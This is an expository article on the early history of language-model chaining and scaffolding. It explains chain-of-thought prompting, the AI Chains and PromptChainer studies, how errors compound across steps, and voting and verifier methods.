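# Model chaining and the first scaffolding frameworks for language models, 2021–2022

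## What one call to a 2021 language model could and could not do

In model chaining, ordinary computer code splits a task into steps, sends each step to a language model separately, and feeds the output of one step into another. The technique took shape in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had shown that a user could give a large model a new task just by describing it in plain language. Researchers and hobbyists soon found that a program wrapped around such a model could get results that the model did not produce in a single attempt. They also connected models to search engines, calculators, documents and web browsers. By the end of 2022, programmers could download general-purpose libraries for this, the best known being LangChain. People now call the software around the model scaffolding, or a harness.

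The basic unit of model chaining and scaffolding is the call, one run of the model that takes in text and returns text. The early techniques mostly compensated for what a single call did badly.

### How a call works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the output is complete. A call that returns a paragraph therefore runs the model a hundred or so times. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) gives the example of a model that receives "I went to the" and continues with "coffee shop".

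To get an answer from the model, the user has to write an input, called a prompt, whose plausible continuation is that answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example made from film reviews. The prompt labels "Subpar acting" Negative and "Beautiful film" Positive, then ends with "Amazing" and a blank where the label should be. The next token is very likely to be one of the two labels. A prompt with solved examples is called few-shot, and one with only an instruction, such as a request to classify the review, is called zero-shot.

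*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, was mainly about few-shot prompting. Until then, the usual way to adapt a model to a task was fine-tuning, which meant training the model further on thousands of labelled examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. The examples in a few-shot prompt affect the computation only while they are in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so the next call starts from the same model. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognised it from training, and they thought the answer might vary from task to task.

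A setting called temperature controls how the software picks a token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives Positive a probability of 80 percent and Negative 20 percent. At temperature 1 the software draws from those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 94 and 6 percent, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Wu and colleagues used 0.7 for brainstorming and 0 for classification.

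The prompt and output together have to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account in one call. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or some 1,400 words at the paper's rate of about 0.7 words per token. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in 2022 with a window of 4,097 tokens, according to a copy of its model table on the wiki of the firm Infosysta. That is still under 3,000 words. Windows have since grown about a hundredfold, to hundreds of thousands of tokens for OpenAI's larger models, according to its *What are tokens and how to count them*.

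### Where a single call broke down

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem in the tests by Brown and colleagues, 80 percent of three-digit problems, and only 9 to 10 percent of five-digit ones. Many of the wrong answers came from a failure to carry a 1. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed such failures partly to how people were using the model. The network has a fixed number of layers, so each pass does the same amount of computation however hard the problem is. If the prompt asks for the sum straight away, the model has to produce the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from all the digits to its right.

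GPT-3's longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted earlier statements. Wu and colleagues attribute this to early flaws accumulating, because each token the model generates becomes input for the next.

Accuracy also depended on details of the prompt, such as the order of its examples. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and changed only their order. Accuracy on new reviews ranged from 54.3 percent, near chance, to 93.4 percent, near the best systems of the day. They found that the model was biased toward labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the training data. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered Negative almost 90 percent of the time. Using sixteen examples did not eliminate the problem, and the accuracy of larger models could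 vary just as much.

A single call also had no access to information from after the model was trained. According to an OpenAI help page, the training data ended in June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and in October 2019 for the smaller models. In a post on the company's forum, *Knowledgebase is out of date*, a user reported that text-davinci-002 gave the year as 2020 and the president as Donald Trump. Joe Biden had taken office five months before the cutoff, so the error was presumably because most of the training text was older. OpenAI now offers built-in search for such questions, but someone using the bare model in 2021 had to find current facts and paste them into the prompt. The space was limited and also had to hold the instructions, the examples and the answer, so a twenty-page report was too long to include.

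### Writing out the steps

Nye and colleagues proposed that, for arithmetic, the model write its intermediate results before the answer, in text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7, records a 6 and a carried 1, adds 2, 5 and 1, and then gives 86. Each pass takes everything written so far as input, so later passes can use earlier results, and a harder sum can take more passes.

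Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on scratchpads in most of their experiments, which changes the weights and so leaves open what a fixed model can do. Two comparisons left the weights unchanged. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials correctly 20.1 percent of the time with a scratchpad and 8.8 percent without one. It predicted the output of short artificial Python programs correctly 26.5 percent of the time with a scratchpad and 11 percent without one. The 26.5 percent depends on a change Nye and colleagues made to the scoring rule. The original rule expected the name "output" on the last line of the scratchpad, but the model kept writing the variable name from the program, so its score under that rule was roughly zero.

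*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompting alone could get a model to write out its steps in ordinary prose and answer more accurately. The prompt for math word problems held eight solved examples, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the examples in its prompt contain no reasoning, but when they do, it writes that 3 apples were left, adds 6 and gets 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the technique raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. PaLM has long since been superseded, but the comparison is clean because the weights and test questions were identical and the only change was whether the eight examples included reasoning.

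It is less clear why writing out the reasoning before the answer helped. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before answering. It scored about the same as it did with no reasoning. It also scored about the same when the reasoning came after the answer, which suggests that the answer depended on the text before it. The result with dots is weaker evidence than it seems, because nothing in training had prepared these models to use them, but it does count against extra computation alone as the explanation.

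Most models below 10 billion parameters performed worse with chain-of-thought prompting because they produced fluent but illogical steps. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" puts the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 9.6 to 29.9 percent on GSM8K. Results also depended on who wrote the examples in the prompt. On a coin-flip tracking task where plain prompting scored 50 percent, one author's examples gave 99.6 percent and another's gave 71.4 percent.

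In both the scratchpad and the chain of thought, the memory is the text written so far. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) models both as a "thought" that comes between question and answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) instead distinguishes them, treating the scratchpad as a working memory and the chain of thought as only a sequence.

### What counts as scaffolding

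Scaffolding is the code and prompts around a language model that determine what the model has to answer, in what order and with which tools, without changing its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* as programs that structure a model's reasoning and the flow of information between copies of it, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the word to an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model.

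The apple problem helps to distinguish scaffolding from fine-tuning and prompting. A laboratory could fine-tune a model on thousands of solved word problems, but this would change the model's weights. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists fine-tuning separately from agent scaffolding, which it places among the enhancements made when a model runs. A user could instead reword the prompt. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that adding "Let's think step by step" is enough to make large models write out their reasoning, but this changes only the input to one call. Even a dozen steps of reasoning can be a single call if no outside program inspects one step before the model writes the next.

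With scaffolding, a program intervenes between calls. It might make one call to extract the quantities from the problem and another to write the calculation, then run the calculation in Python and make a third call to put the result into a sentence. It can also check an output, discard it or try again. Some recent papers define scaffolding more broadly. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), for example, counts a chain-of-thought instruction as one of five components of a scaffold.

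Suppose a program gives the model the apple problem twenty times and reports the most common answer. (The temperature has to be above 0, or all twenty answers will normally be the same.) Code outside the model decides how many times to ask and which answer to report, so this is scaffolding as defined here, though only just. It is not a chain, because no output becomes input to another call. Davidson and colleagues put methods that generate several candidates and pick one in a separate category, "solution choice", though they concede that their categories overlap. The vote can be right even when any single call is more likely to be wrong than right, for example if the right answer comes up eight times in twenty and no wrong answer comes up more than four times.

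Wei and colleagues added a calculator to some of their tests, but still made only one call to the model per problem. Some chains of thought were sound except for arithmetic errors, so after the model had finished, a Python program recomputed the equations and carried the corrected values forward. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's LaMDA model from 57.9 to 69.3 percent.

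It is hard to say whether the model deserves credit for those eleven points. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability that it already has but does not display under a plain prompt. The term sometimes fits. With one of the prompts that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-3 labelled far too many film reviews Positive. Raising the cutoff for that label from a probability of 50 percent to 68 percent would have made it 94 percent accurate, so the model's probabilities already separated positive reviews from negative ones. The LaMDA case is different because Python did the arithmetic that the model had got wrong.

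When performance depends on the code around a model, it is hard to say what the model's own ability is, and this remains true of newer models. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that scaffolding substantially improved a frozen model with only 8 billion parameters. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds around the same model and finds that those that scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark also cost more to run. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, though an agent that gets further also has more to do, which could itself raise the cost. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether a bare model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave.

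## Splitting a task into a chain of prompts

Chaining gives each step of a problem its own call to the model, whereas chain-of-thought prompting keeps every step inside one call. Wu and colleagues introduced the idea under that name in *AI Chains*, which they first posted on 4 October 2021, a few months before the paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and last revised on 17 March 2022. A chain in their sense is a fixed sequence or graph of calls, where a person decides the steps in advance and the model carries them out.

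Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid three weaknesses of a single call: difficulty with multi-step reasoning, repetitive and drifting output, and sensitivity to the prompt. In a chain, each call has only one step to work out. Each output is short, so it has less room to drift, and one call can gather varied ideas before another writes them up. The benefit for prompt sensitivity is less obvious because, although a narrow prompt is easier to get right than a broad one, a chain has more prompts to get right.

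*AI Chains* is a paper about human-computer interaction, and much of its interest is in letting people see and correct the intermediate steps. (Ought, a research nonprofit, argued separately that visible steps would help people supervise a model's reasoning.)

### A method from crowdsourcing

Software was splitting work into small steps for people to do long before language models could do any of them. On a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a program posts small paid tasks that people do online. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) described an add-in for Microsoft Word that used these workers to shorten and proofread text.

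The workers were unreliable. Bernstein and colleagues give a rule of thumb that about 30 percent of results on open-ended tasks were poor. One worker asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes corrected a single character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, put in ten synonyms in a row. Workers also added mistakes, such as cutting the title *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice*, and these compounded when one worker's output became another's input.

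Their remedy was a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers mark passages that could be tighter, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20 percent of them marked. Five workers then rewrite each passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can change only the marked text. Finally, five workers who wrote none of the rewrites vote out versions that contain mistakes or alter the meaning. Finding and fixing are separate jobs because a lazy worker who did both would always pick the easiest mistake to fix.

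The vote was a mediocre filter. In a test with 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these, along with 15 cuts that were fine, so the share of grammatical suggestions rose only from 71 to 80 percent. Voting did better in proofreading, where the workers picked the best of several corrections and so needed only one good candidate. The system fixed 29 of the 33 errors it had flagged, although 28 of the 62 proposed corrections were ungrammatical.

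Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea of small steps from crowdsourcing workflows but had a model carry them out. A model is much faster and cheaper than a crowd. Bernstein and colleagues paid an average of $1.41 to shorten one paragraph, and the median wait for workers was 18.5 minutes. The analogy is weaker at the Verify stage, because the same model usually writes and checks the text in a chain, whereas *Soylent* had different people do the two jobs.

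Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, surveyed 68 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and 39 on chains, and rebuilt three crowdsourcing workflows with a model. They advise designers to account for a model's limited ability to check its own output. They also found that random variation between a model's outputs is a poor substitute for differences between people, so designers have to prompt for variety explicitly. *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* also tried to reproduce whole crowdsourcing pipelines with models. Success depended partly on the skills each step required and partly on how well the designer understood the model.

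### Eight primitive operations

A chain is only useful if a single model call can do each step fairly reliably. To identify candidate steps, Wu and colleagues collected 73 demonstrations of language models and sorted what the models did into eight narrow tasks, which they called primitive operations.

| Operation | What the call does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Assigns the input to a category | Decide whether a suggestion is practical |
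| Factual query | Asks the model for a fact | Name the artist who recorded a song |
| Generation | Writes something new from the input | Write a journal of a day in Paris |
| Ideation | Produces a list of ideas or examples | List situations in which a tourist needs to speak French |
| Information extraction | Picks something out of the input | Find the musician named in a message |
| Rewriting | Turns one text into another | Translate a sentence into French |
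| Split points | Turns one text into several | Break a paragraph of criticism into separate problems |
| Compose points | Turns several texts into one | Merge suggestions into a paragraph |

Classification sorts the input. Factual queries, generation and ideation draw new material out of the model, and the other four operations rearrange material already in the prompt. This affects how a designer can check a step. A program or a person can check an extracted name against the text in the prompt, but can't check the answer to a factual query that way.

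The list reflects what people had chosen to demonstrate by 2021, and people normally demonstrate successes. It is therefore better evidence of what a model could sometimes do in one call than of how often the model succeeded.

### The peer-review chain

The main example in *AI Chains* starts with a paragraph about an imaginary colleague called Alex, who has three problems with the way he gives presentations. The user wants to send Alex a friendly paragraph with one to three suggestions for each problem. The chain has three steps:

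1. A split-points call turns the paragraph into a list of problems, one of which is "too much text".
2. An ideation step makes a separate call for each problem and asks for short suggestions for improvement.
3. A compose-points call receives the problems and the suggestions and writes the friendly paragraph.

With three problems, the chain takes five calls. The code builds each prompt by filling in the blanks in a template. The three prompts in the ideation step share an instruction. Each then adds its own problem and a label ending in a colon, such as "Short suggestions for improvement:", and the model continues from there. LangChain later packaged such templates for reuse.

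Each operation also has a data type, which determines whether the code treats an output as one piece of text or as a list. The model returns only a string, so after the split-points call, the code has to divide that string into separate problems before it can start the three ideation calls. This step, called parsing, is a common point of failure in chains.

Each call can also have its own temperature. In Wu and colleagues' other task, the user makes English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. One call lists types of interaction a visitor might have, another writes English sentences for each, and a third translates the sentences. A higher temperature adds variety but makes translation less reliable, and a single prompt for the whole task would have to use one setting for both. Four people in the study noticed this and raised the temperature for the steps that generate ideas.

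The interface drew the chain as a diagram and showed the text passed between steps. A user could edit a prompt, correct a suggestion before the last call used it, or add steps and change how they were connected.

### What twenty users did with it

Wu and colleagues tested the interface with 20 people at a large software company, among them designers, linguists and data analysts. None were machine-learning experts, and half had never written a prompt. Ten people did the peer-review task and ten made flashcards. Each person did the task twice, once with the chain and once with Sandbox, a plain text box modelled on OpenAI's page for trying GPT-3. The order varied between participants. Both interfaces ran the same 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA.

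Two raters then compared each person's two results without knowing which interface had produced them. One preferred the chained result in 17 of the 20 pairs, and the other in 16. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the system 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with Sandbox, and its transparency 5.4 with the chain and 3.8 with Sandbox. The largest difference was in whether the system helped them think through the task, which they rated 6.0 with the chain and 3.6 with Sandbox. They spent an average of 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 with Sandbox, but this difference was not statistically significant.

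In the logs, 51 percent of Sandbox runs repeated the previous run unchanged, in the hope of a better result, compared with 36 percent of runs with the chain. People also edited differently. With the chain, 77 percent of edits refined the model's existing output, compared with 41 percent in Sandbox, where people more often deleted the output and started again.

People also used more of the model's abilities with a chain than in Sandbox. In Sandbox, four of the ten flashcard makers used LaMDA only to translate and wrote the English sentences themselves, although the default prompts showed that it could write those too. One participant complained that "I'm doing all the specific work". Another asked for new sentences and translations in a single instruction, but the model could not follow it, so the participant went back to writing the sentences by hand. Three of the ten people on the peer-review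 task asked the model for suggestions and then merged them themselves.

Wu and colleagues describe this as capitalising on the model's latent capabilities, which is close to what researchers now call elicitation. But some capabilities went unseen in Sandbox because of a limitation of the model, and others because of how people used it. LaMDA could not carry out the combined instruction, although it could carry out the two halves separately. The people who used it only to translate had not asked for anything else, and a list of suggested uses might have helped them as much as a chain.

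The study had other limitations. It covered two tasks, both chosen because the researchers expected chains to help, and its participants all worked for one company. The default chains contained the researchers' own view of how to do each task well. Sandbox users also received prompts that worked reasonably well, including a two-step template for peer review, so the comparison did not heavily favor chains. Still, the two conditions differed in how they divided the task and how the screen presented it, and the study cannot separate these effects.

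### Chains with nobody watching

A person and a model jointly produced the results that the raters preferred. Participants read each step's output, corrected it and reran the step if they disliked the result. The study therefore supports the claim that chains help people work with a model. It had no condition in which the chain ran from start to finish by itself, so it provides little evidence on whether an unattended chain beats a single call.

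Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of chains. In their study, crowdsourced raters preferred short stories written by a chain to stories from a single zero-shot prompt.

A recent result goes the other way. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave several models a data analysis either as one long prompt or as a series of smaller ones. In the series, each step produced a script that had to run before the next could start. Most models completed the analysis more often when they got all the instructions at once. The most extreme case was Gemini Flash 3, which produced all the expected files in every run with a single prompt and in none with several. Each time, the script from the second step handled a file path incorrectly and nothing after it could run. With a single prompt, the model wrote one script whose parts agreed with each other. (The measure was whether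 the files appeared, which does not guarantee that the analysis in them was right.)

In the peer-review study, a participant would have noticed a fault like this at once and corrected it by hand. The error was small, and it caused a failure only because nobody was there to fix it.

### PromptChainer and the joints between steps

The participants in the first study mostly used chains that someone else had designed. In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (March 2022) asked what people need to build their own. They again used LaMDA. The paper describes a visual editor in which a user places boxes, called nodes, on a canvas and draws lines between them to show where each output goes.

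The editor had three groups of nodes. Model nodes called the language model and either passed on its output or used it to choose a branch. Helper nodes ran ordinary code to reformat text, filter it or score it for rudeness. Communication nodes took in data, let an end user edit data partway through the chain, or called an outside service. One chain, a music chatbot, used all three. A model node decided whether a message was about music, and another could list country artists as "1) Garth Brooks 2) George Strait". A helper node split the list at the numbers, and a communication node sent a query to YouTube.

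Chains could break at joins like the one between the list and the helper node. In ordinary programming, a function has a signature, which fixes what it takes in and what it returns. Wu and colleagues found that model calls had no stable signature. If someone improved the wording of a prompt and the model began to answer with a numbered list instead of short phrases, the next step received input it could not handle, and the whole chain could fail. The person who made the edit might not suspect a problem, since the new output looked fine on its own.

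PromptChainer offered two partial remedies, though neither could force the model to keep to a format. When a user renamed a blank in a prompt template, the editor renamed the matching input on the node, so no connection pointed to a name that no longer existed. The tool also supplied example prompts whose output suited the ready-made helpers.

Format errors tend to be easy to detect. If the splitter finds no numbers, the program can stop and report it. But if the model lists Garth Brooks as a jazz musician, the splitter still works and passes the mistake to the next node. *PlanCompiler* (2026) similarly distinguishes structural errors, which software can rule out by analysing a workflow before it runs, from semantic errors, such as a wrong choice of parameter. Semantic errors need human review, tests or a repair loop.

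For errors that got through, the editor had debugging tools modeled on those programmers use. Users could test one node by itself on made-up inputs, or run the whole chain and read a log of each node's output. They could also set a breakpoint to pause the chain at a chosen node, correct that node's output by hand, and let the rest of the chain continue. If the final result was then good, the fault lay at that node or an earlier one.

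Three designers and a developer, all Google employees, tried the editor on their own ideas. Each built a working chain, with an average of 5.5 nodes. One writer wanted a story to end with "The End" and added the phrase as the last point of the outline. The next node, which wrote a paragraph for each point, produced "The End The End The End". The solution was to remove the phrase from the prompt and have a helper node add it with a line of code.

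The same story had an error that no parser could catch. Its hero, Morris, hated eating flies, but the ending implied that they were his favourite food, because separate calls wrote the paragraphs without access to each other's output. Splitting a task removes distractions from each call, but it can also remove information that the call needs. One pilot user had a similar problem and added an extra input to carry earlier outputs forward by hand.

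The study had only four participants, too few to support general claims, and did not compare their chains with single prompts. The participants had also prepared tasks they already believed needed several calls. The paper is more useful as an early record of what goes wrong when people build chains. *Prompt Sapper* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later criticised the earlier visual approach for supporting only straight and parallel flows, without loops or variables, and introduced an editor that had both.

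### The arithmetic of errors

PromptChainer listed cascading errors among the main difficulties of building a chain. Suppose that each of the five calls in the peer-review chain has an independent 90 percent chance of producing acceptable output, and that any failure spoils the result. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, it is *p*ⁿ. For the whole chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each call would have to succeed 97.9 percent of the time.

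A five-step chain that succeeds 59 percent of the time is still an improvement if a single call manages the whole task only 40 percent of the time. If the single call succeeds 70 percent of the time, each of the five steps has to reach 93 percent to match it, and if it succeeds 95 percent of the time, each step has to reach 99 percent. Splitting a task helps only when the smaller steps are easier by a wide enough margin, and the steps have to be more reliable when a better model can do more of the tasks in a single call.

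The eight chains that users built in the PromptChainer study and its pilot contained 27 model nodes, an average of 3.4 per chain. Most of the other nodes were ordinary code that does the same thing every time. If each model call succeeded 90 percent of the time and each node ran only once, a chain of average size would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to some level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. When accuracy per step is already high, small improvements greatly increase this number. With *s* at one half, a model that is right 90 percent of the time per step can complete about seven steps, compared with 69 at 99 percent and nearly 700 at 99.9 percent.

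#### Adding a check

The formula changes if something inspects each output. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes such a check with four numbers. The catch rate *c* is the share of errors that the check flags, and the fix rate *r* is the share of flagged errors that it then repairs. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that it flags, and the breakage rate *b* is the share of those that it spoils by "correcting" them. The chance that a step comes out right is then

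*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

The first part counts correct outputs that survive the check, and the second counts errors that the check repairs. The table applies this to five steps, each right 90 percent of the time. The rates are illustrative.

| Check after every step | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| A person who repairs 80% of errors and spoils nothing | 98% | 90% |
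| An automatic check that repairs 60% of errors, flags 2% of correct outputs and spoils half of those | 95% | 78% |
| The same automatic check, but flagging 20% of correct outputs | 87% | 50% |

An attentive person makes a large difference, which is one reason to doubt that the peer-review study's results carry over to unattended chains. The setup in the last row gives worse results than having no check. With these rates, the automatic check makes results worse once it flags more than about 13 percent of correct outputs.

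That limit depends on how good the model is. If each step were right 99 percent of the time, the same check would start to do harm at a false-alarm rate of about 1.2 percent, because it would have more correct outputs to spoil and far fewer errors to fix. A check that helped a chain built on a 2021 model could therefore make a chain built on a better model less reliable.

A person can also intervene only once. If they check the output after the third of five steps and correct every error so far, only the last two steps can still fail, and the chance of success rises from 59 to 81 percent. A breakpoint lets a user do this. The user needs the original material, though, because an error from the first step may look plausible by the third.

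### When the steps are not independent

The figure of 59 percent assumes that failures in different steps are unrelated. If one input in ten is so confusing that every step fails on it, and every step succeeds on the rest, the chain succeeds 90 percent of the time, as often as each step does. If each of the five steps instead fails on a different tenth of the inputs, half of all inputs hit a failure and the chain succeeds only 50 percent of the time. A chain of five steps that are each 90 percent accurate can therefore be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent accurate.

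*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats *p*ⁿ as an aid to intuition for this reason. It adds that the true figure can fall below *p*ⁿ when one wrong assumption invalidates everything that depends on it. Such a cascade increases the number of faulty steps, but it does not by itself lower the chance of a flawless run, because the run stopped being flawless at the first error. That chance falls below *p*ⁿ when a step does worse inside the chain than it did in testing. A designer who tests each prompt on tidy examples will measure a higher *p* than the step achieves on text generated by another call.

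Several results suggest that this gap is real. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that model pipelines lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at their interfaces. It also cites work in which model-written software tests caught 25 percent of faults when written independently of the code and 14 percent when written after it. A model that has just read faulty code may write tests that accept the fault.

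In a typical pipeline, a later step is also unlikely to detect an earlier mistake. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes pipelines in which each stage receives only the previous stage's text, with no source documents and no indication of how certain any statement is. The peer-review chain has a mild form of this problem. Its last call receives the problems and the suggestions, so if the split-points call misreads the paragraph about Alex, nothing in the final prompt contradicts the mistake.

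Passing on more text can also make a model less accurate if that text contains earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned at length before answering were largely unaffected.

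In that experiment, the model received its whole history. In a chain, the code controls what each call receives, so a designer can pass on a corrected total without the record of how the model arrived at it. The designer of the Morris story had the opposite problem, because each call received too little context. There is no general rule for how much context to pass on, so chain builders had to work it out for each step.

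Repeating a call can also reduce errors. If code runs each step three times and takes the majority answer, the accuracy of a step rises from 90 to 97.2 percent, and that of a five-step chain from 59 to 87 percent. This too requires the attempts to fail independently. Gemini Flash 3 mishandled the file path in every run, and voting cannot correct a mistake that every run makes.

Under the right conditions, voting can keep a very long chain free of errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used models to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. Without any check, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of a perfect run. The system sampled at least three answers for every move, kept sampling until one had enough votes, and finished without an error. Most moves needed only the first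 few samples, so the extra sampling for difficult moves added little to the total.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step has the same form and code can check whether two answers are the same move. Two friendly paragraphs to Alex will almost never match word for word, so a program would need another model call to judge which is better before it could vote on them, and that call can also be wrong.

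## Chains as probabilistic programs: language model cascades

Unless every call uses temperature 0, a chain can give a different output each time it runs, so it defines a probability distribution over outputs. In July 2022, Dohan and colleagues at Google proposed describing chains as probabilistic programs whose variables are pieces of text. They called such a program a language model cascade.

Dohan and colleagues presented the idea as a poster at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their paper contains one small experiment. They spend most of it arguing that several recent methods, including chain-of-thought prompting and the use of calculators, are the same kind of program, so a technique developed for one might work for the others.

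### Sampling and conditioning

Probabilistic programming means writing a statistical model as a computer program. In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton gives the example of a poll of 100 voters that splits 51 to 49, and asks how likely the leading side is to win. The program picks a true vote share at random between 0 and 1, simulates 100 voters with that share, and records the simulated poll and the winner. A computer runs this millions of times and discards every run whose simulated poll differs from the real one. The leading side wins in 58 percent of the remaining runs.

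The example uses the two operations that a probabilistic program adds to ordinary code: sampling, which draws a value at random, and conditioning, which limits the runs to those that agree with something already known, here the result of the poll. The simplest way to condition is to throw away the runs that disagree, which is called rejection sampling. Because the program describes only the model, a statistician can replace rejection sampling with a faster method without changing the program.

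In a cascade, the random values are strings. Each call to the model assigns every possible output string a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These probabilities depend on the prompt, so a call defines a conditional distribution, written *p*(output | prompt). A program that makes several calls defines a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of outputs.

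The basic example in Dohan and colleagues is chain-of-thought prompting. In simplified form, the program is:

```
def solve(question):
    thought = sample(model, question)
    answer = sample(model, question, thought)
    return answer
```

With *Q* for the question, *T* for the thought and *A* for the answer, the joint distribution is

*p*(*T*, *A* | *Q*) = *p*(*T* | *Q*) × *p*(*A* | *Q*, *T*).

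An ordinary chain runs only forwards, from question to thought to answer. In a cascade, each variable is named, and a user can fix any of them to a known value. If the user fixes the question and the answer, the same program describes the thoughts that could have led from one to the other.

### Adding up the thoughts

Someone who wants an answer usually doesn't care which thought led to it. The probability of an answer is then the sum over every thought that could have produced it:

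*p*(*A* | *Q*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> *p*(*A* | *Q*, *T*) × *p*(*T* | *Q*).

In statistics, marginalising over the thoughts means summing each answer's probability across every thought that could lead to it. Suppose a model has only three possible thoughts about a problem, and each leads to one answer with certainty. Thought 1 has a probability of 0.40 and leads to "12". Thoughts 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, and both lead to "15". A program that keeps only the most likely thought will answer 12, but summing over the thoughts gives 15 a probability of 0.60, which makes it the model's most likely answer.

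Real models have far too many possible thoughts to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> strings of 100 tokens. A vote like the earlier one on the apple problem estimates the sum, because the share of samples that give an answer approximates that answer's probability. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced this method in March. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, and that of code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model trained on code, from 60.1 to 78.0 percent. Weak models gained fewer percentage points. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

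Wang and colleagues described their method as "sample-and-marginalize", but justified it mainly by the intuition that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree with each other more than incorrect ones. The formula explains why weighting each vote by the probability of the text behind it lowered PaLM's score on GSM8K to 59.9 percent. A thought with a probability of 0.40 already appears in about 40 percent of samples, so the weighting counts that probability twice. In the example with three thoughts, this would cut the share of 15 from 60 to 54 percent. The distortion is much worse in real text, because the probabilities of long strings differ by orders of magnitude and a few outputs can decide the vote. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length, the weights became nearly equal and the score returned to 74.1 percent.

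A vote finds the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong, so taking more samples does not improve accuracy on every question. In the example, if 15 is correct, accuracy rises from 60 percent with one sample to 68 percent with a vote among five and about 90 percent with a vote among 41. If 12 is correct, accuracy falls from 40 percent with one sample to 32 percent with five and about 10 percent with 41. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, with diminishing returns after about 40. This can hold on average over a benchmark.

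### Verifiers as conditioning

A second judgement can correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions and had it write 100 for each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained the verifier on those labels. For a new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the program returned the one the verifier scored highest. The verifier did not help when training data was scarce, but with enough data it improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

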